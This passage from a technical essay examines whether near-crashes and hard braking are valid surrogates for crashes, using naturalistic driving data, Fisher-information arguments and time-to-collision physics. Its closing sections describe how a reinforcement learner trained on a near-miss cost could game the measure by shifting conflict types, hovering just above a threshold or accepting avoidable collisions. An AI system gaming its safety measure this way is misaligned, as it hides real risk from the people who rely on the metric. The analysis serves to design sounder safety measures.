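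Drivers with more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. In their regression, each additional near-crash multiplied a driver's expected number of crashes by 1.23, with a 95% interval of about 1.14 to 1.33. A driver with no near-crashes had an expected 0.1 crashes, and a driver with ten had 0.8. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, a 2015 critique, misreads the regression coefficient of 0.21 as a modest correlation. But he points out that a single trait, such as a tendency to speed, could account for most of the relationship. Near-crashes would then identify risky drivers without showing what causes serious crashes.

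The link between near misses and crashes is positive, but its strength varies by place. Li, Shahane and colleagues compared hard braking, recorded by cars connected to Google's Android Auto, with police-reported crashes on about 165,000 road segments in Virginia and California. In both states, segments with more hard braking had more crashes after adjustment for road type, ramps and lanes. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold higher braking rate corresponds to about 70% more crashes in Virginia and 5% more in California. Part of the difference may arise because the braking records cover recent months while the crash records cover ten years.

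The match can be closer when researchers pair one kind of conflict with one kind of crash. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes a comparison of eight signalised intersections over 4.5 years. Hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly rank-correlated with rear-end crashes. Eight sites is a small sample, but the result is consistent with Knipling's position. He objects to mixing different kinds of event in one count, but accepts that hard braking may be a usable model for forward collisions in traffic.

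The 100-car data show why mixing matters. The last column below gives crashes as a fraction of crashes and near-crashes combined.

| Conflict | Crashes | Near-crashes | Share that were crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 4% |
| With a vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 15% |
| With a vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 1% |
| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 33% |
| With an object or obstacle | 9 | 6 | 60% |
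| All types, including those not listed | 69 | 761 | 8% |

Conflicts with a vehicle ahead make up half of the near-crashes but only about a fifth of the crashes. The closest comparison to a robot among pillars is the row for objects and obstacles, where crashes outnumbered near-crashes. The numbers in that row are small, and most of the single-vehicle crashes were very minor contacts such as tyre strikes.

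Knipling calculated that the two kinds of event have almost identical distributions over weather conditions, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is only 0.44 for conflict type and 0.18 for the action that started the event. The high correlation for weather may be weak evidence about causes, because most driving happens in ordinary weather.

### Drivers who don't react

Drivers in the 100-car study reacted in 95% of near-crashes but in 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes for which Guo and colleagues report driver reaction and in 5 of 14 crashes. Much of this difference follows from the definition, since an event without contact counts as a near-crash only if someone had to take evasive action.

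Guo and colleagues argue that a driver's reaction is the last step in an event, not one of the risk factors that set it off, so a difference in reactions doesn't rule out using near-crashes as a substitute for crashes. Knipling replies that a missing or faulty reaction is often the cause of the crash. In a national study of serious truck crashes, such failures accounted for 65% of drivers' known critical errors.

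Truck data support Knipling on this point. Truck drivers made no avoidance manoeuvre in 1.5% of 915 events recorded by instrumented trucks, mostly near misses, compared with 43.8% of injury and fatal crashes. In another truck study, such events were least frequent just before dawn, when crashes caused by sleeping drivers peak. A sleeping driver doesn't brake hard or swerve, so a count based on evasive manoeuvres can fall while the danger rises.

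This criticism applies less to the distance-based costs that robots use, because a range finder registers a close pass whether or not the robot reacted. But a cost based on hard braking or sudden steering would also miss close passes in which the robot did not react.

Guo and colleagues also found that pooling the two kinds of event consistently biased the estimated effect of each risk factor downward, although the estimates were more precise than with crashes alone. Suppose drowsiness is present in 30% of crashes, 20% of near-crashes and 10% of normal driving. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of drowsiness in events with the odds in normal driving, is 3.9 for crashes alone. With ten near-crashes for every crash, pooling lowers it to 2.4. Pooling understates the effect of a factor that makes drivers less able to escape a conflict, because the near-crashes come from drivers who escaped.

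More recent work tries to separate near-crashes by severity. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by hand. It concludes that they are useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity, but that extreme crashes still need work. Another approach lets the share of conflicts that become crashes vary with the circumstances. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* did this and predicted crash frequencies reasonably well, but it used only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

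### The Fisher-information argument

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, make a mathematical case for learning from near misses. They treat each time step of driving as a trial that ends in a crash with probability $p$, which they put between one in a billion and one in a million. Fisher information measures how much a single observation narrows down an unknown quantity. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

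$$I(p)=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\approx\frac1p.$$

The Cramér–Rao bound limits how precise any unbiased estimate can be. With $N$ independent steps, the variance is at least $1/(N\,I(p))$, where $I(p)$ is the Fisher information from one step, so the relative error for rare events is at least about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. The toy robot's error formula gives the same value, so no other unbiased estimator can do better from the crash record alone. If the probability of a crash is one in a billion per step and there are ten steps per second, collecting the 100 crashes needed for 10% precision takes more than 300 years of driving.

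Li, Cao and colleagues propose adding near misses, which they define as steps without a crash whose crash probability under a model exceeds a threshold. If such steps occur with probability $\alpha$, the relative error falls to about $1/\sqrt{N(p+\alpha)}$. In the 100-car study, the error is about 12% with the 69 crashes alone and 3.5% with all 830 events.

The smaller error applies to $p+\alpha$, the rate of crashes and near misses together. To get the crash rate, the researcher has to multiply by the share of events that are crashes, $\rho=p/(p+\alpha)$, and that share is uncertain too. If it comes from the same data, the squared relative errors add up to

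$$\frac{1}{N(p+\alpha)}+\frac{1-\rho}{Np}=\frac{\rho}{Np}+\frac{1-\rho}{Np}=\frac{1}{Np},$$

which is exactly the squared error from crashes alone. The near misses have added nothing to the estimate of the crash rate.

Near misses do help if a larger, earlier record has already established $\rho$, or if the aim is only to compare two policies with the same $\rho$. In the 100-car study, crashes and near misses together were 12 times as frequent as crashes alone, so a comparison that needs a year of crash data would need about a month of the combined data. Picking out the near misses also requires a model, and training that model on crash records runs into the same shortage of crashes.

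### Why moderate times to collision are ambiguous

Li, Cao and colleagues consider the measures that their proposal would use, such as time to collision, reliable for ranking how severe conflicts are but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. There is no agreed relation between crash risk and times to collision of about 1.0 to 2.5 seconds, and many approaches below 1.5 seconds end safely. The correlation between conflicts and crashes also changes with the setting, the threshold and the design of the study.

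Braking distance explains part of the ambiguity. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ and brakes at $b$ can stop in time only if the time to collision is at least $v/(2b)$. With hard braking of 7 m/s², that is about 1 second at 50 km/h and 2.1 seconds at 108 km/h. At a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, the slower driver has half a second to react, while the faster one cannot avoid the obstacle by braking. The outcome also depends on the driver's attention and the road surface, which the records often omit.

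A very short time to collision is a clearer warning but a rarer one, which removes some of the advantage of counting near misses. Researchers can use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample, to extrapolate from the shortest times to the crash rate. Li, Cao and colleagues object that this requires hard-to-verify assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The crash counts used to check such estimates also have errors, because police reports miss 30% to 40% of minor crashes.

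### When a policy learns to lower the count

The drivers in these studies drove as usual, with no target for near-crashes, and researchers counted the near-crashes afterwards. A learner with a near-miss cost changes its behaviour to lower the count, which can change the share of near misses that end in a collision, as with the two policies that had 10 and 4 near misses per run. In the terms of Laidlaw and colleagues, ordinary human driving is the base policy, and the traffic evidence applies only to policies close to it.

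Suppose a policy halves its conflicts with vehicles ahead but doubles its conflicts with obstacles, parked cars and the edge of the road. Based on the 100-car figures, near-crashes would fall by 17% and crashes would rise by 43%, if the share of crashes within each type of conflict stays the same. A learner that counts every near miss equally would score this as an improvement.

A learner can also exploit the threshold. Human times to collision vary widely, so the number below 1.5 seconds indicates how often even shorter ones occur. But a policy trained to avoid values below 1.5 seconds might keep the time to collision at 1.6 seconds every time. Nobody could infer its crash rate from the resulting near-miss count of zero.

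Costs on evasive manoeuvres are even riskier. Suppose hard braking and a collision each cost 1, and a robot that doesn't brake in a certain situation collides 60% of the time. Braking then costs 1, while not braking costs 0.6 on average. A limit on the combined cost still caps the number of collisions, but within that limit the learner can lower its cost by accepting collisions that it could have avoided.

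The mix of crashes can differ between automated vehicles and human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the crashes of automated driving systems with those of human drivers, reports that Waymo's largest reduction over 56.7 million miles was in vehicle-to-vehicle crashes at intersections. In Californian reports from 2014 to 2017, most crashes of automated test vehicles were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit them. The comparison covers only crashes, so it doesn't show whether near misses shifted in the same way. A conversion ratio from human driving may therefore not fit automated vehicles.

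Some truck fleets may soon provide a better test. *Behavior, not miles, drives truck crash risk, Motive reports* (Shchedrina, 2026) describes a forecast by the fleet-technology company Motive that fleets will rely increasingly on near-collisions recorded by dashcams. These near-collisions now outnumber collisions seven to one. Drivers whose managers judge them on near-collisions have a reason to lower the count. If collisions fell in proportion, that would be evidence that the two remain linked even when drivers have this incentive, though a driver has far fewer attempts than a reinforcement learner to find a way around the measure.
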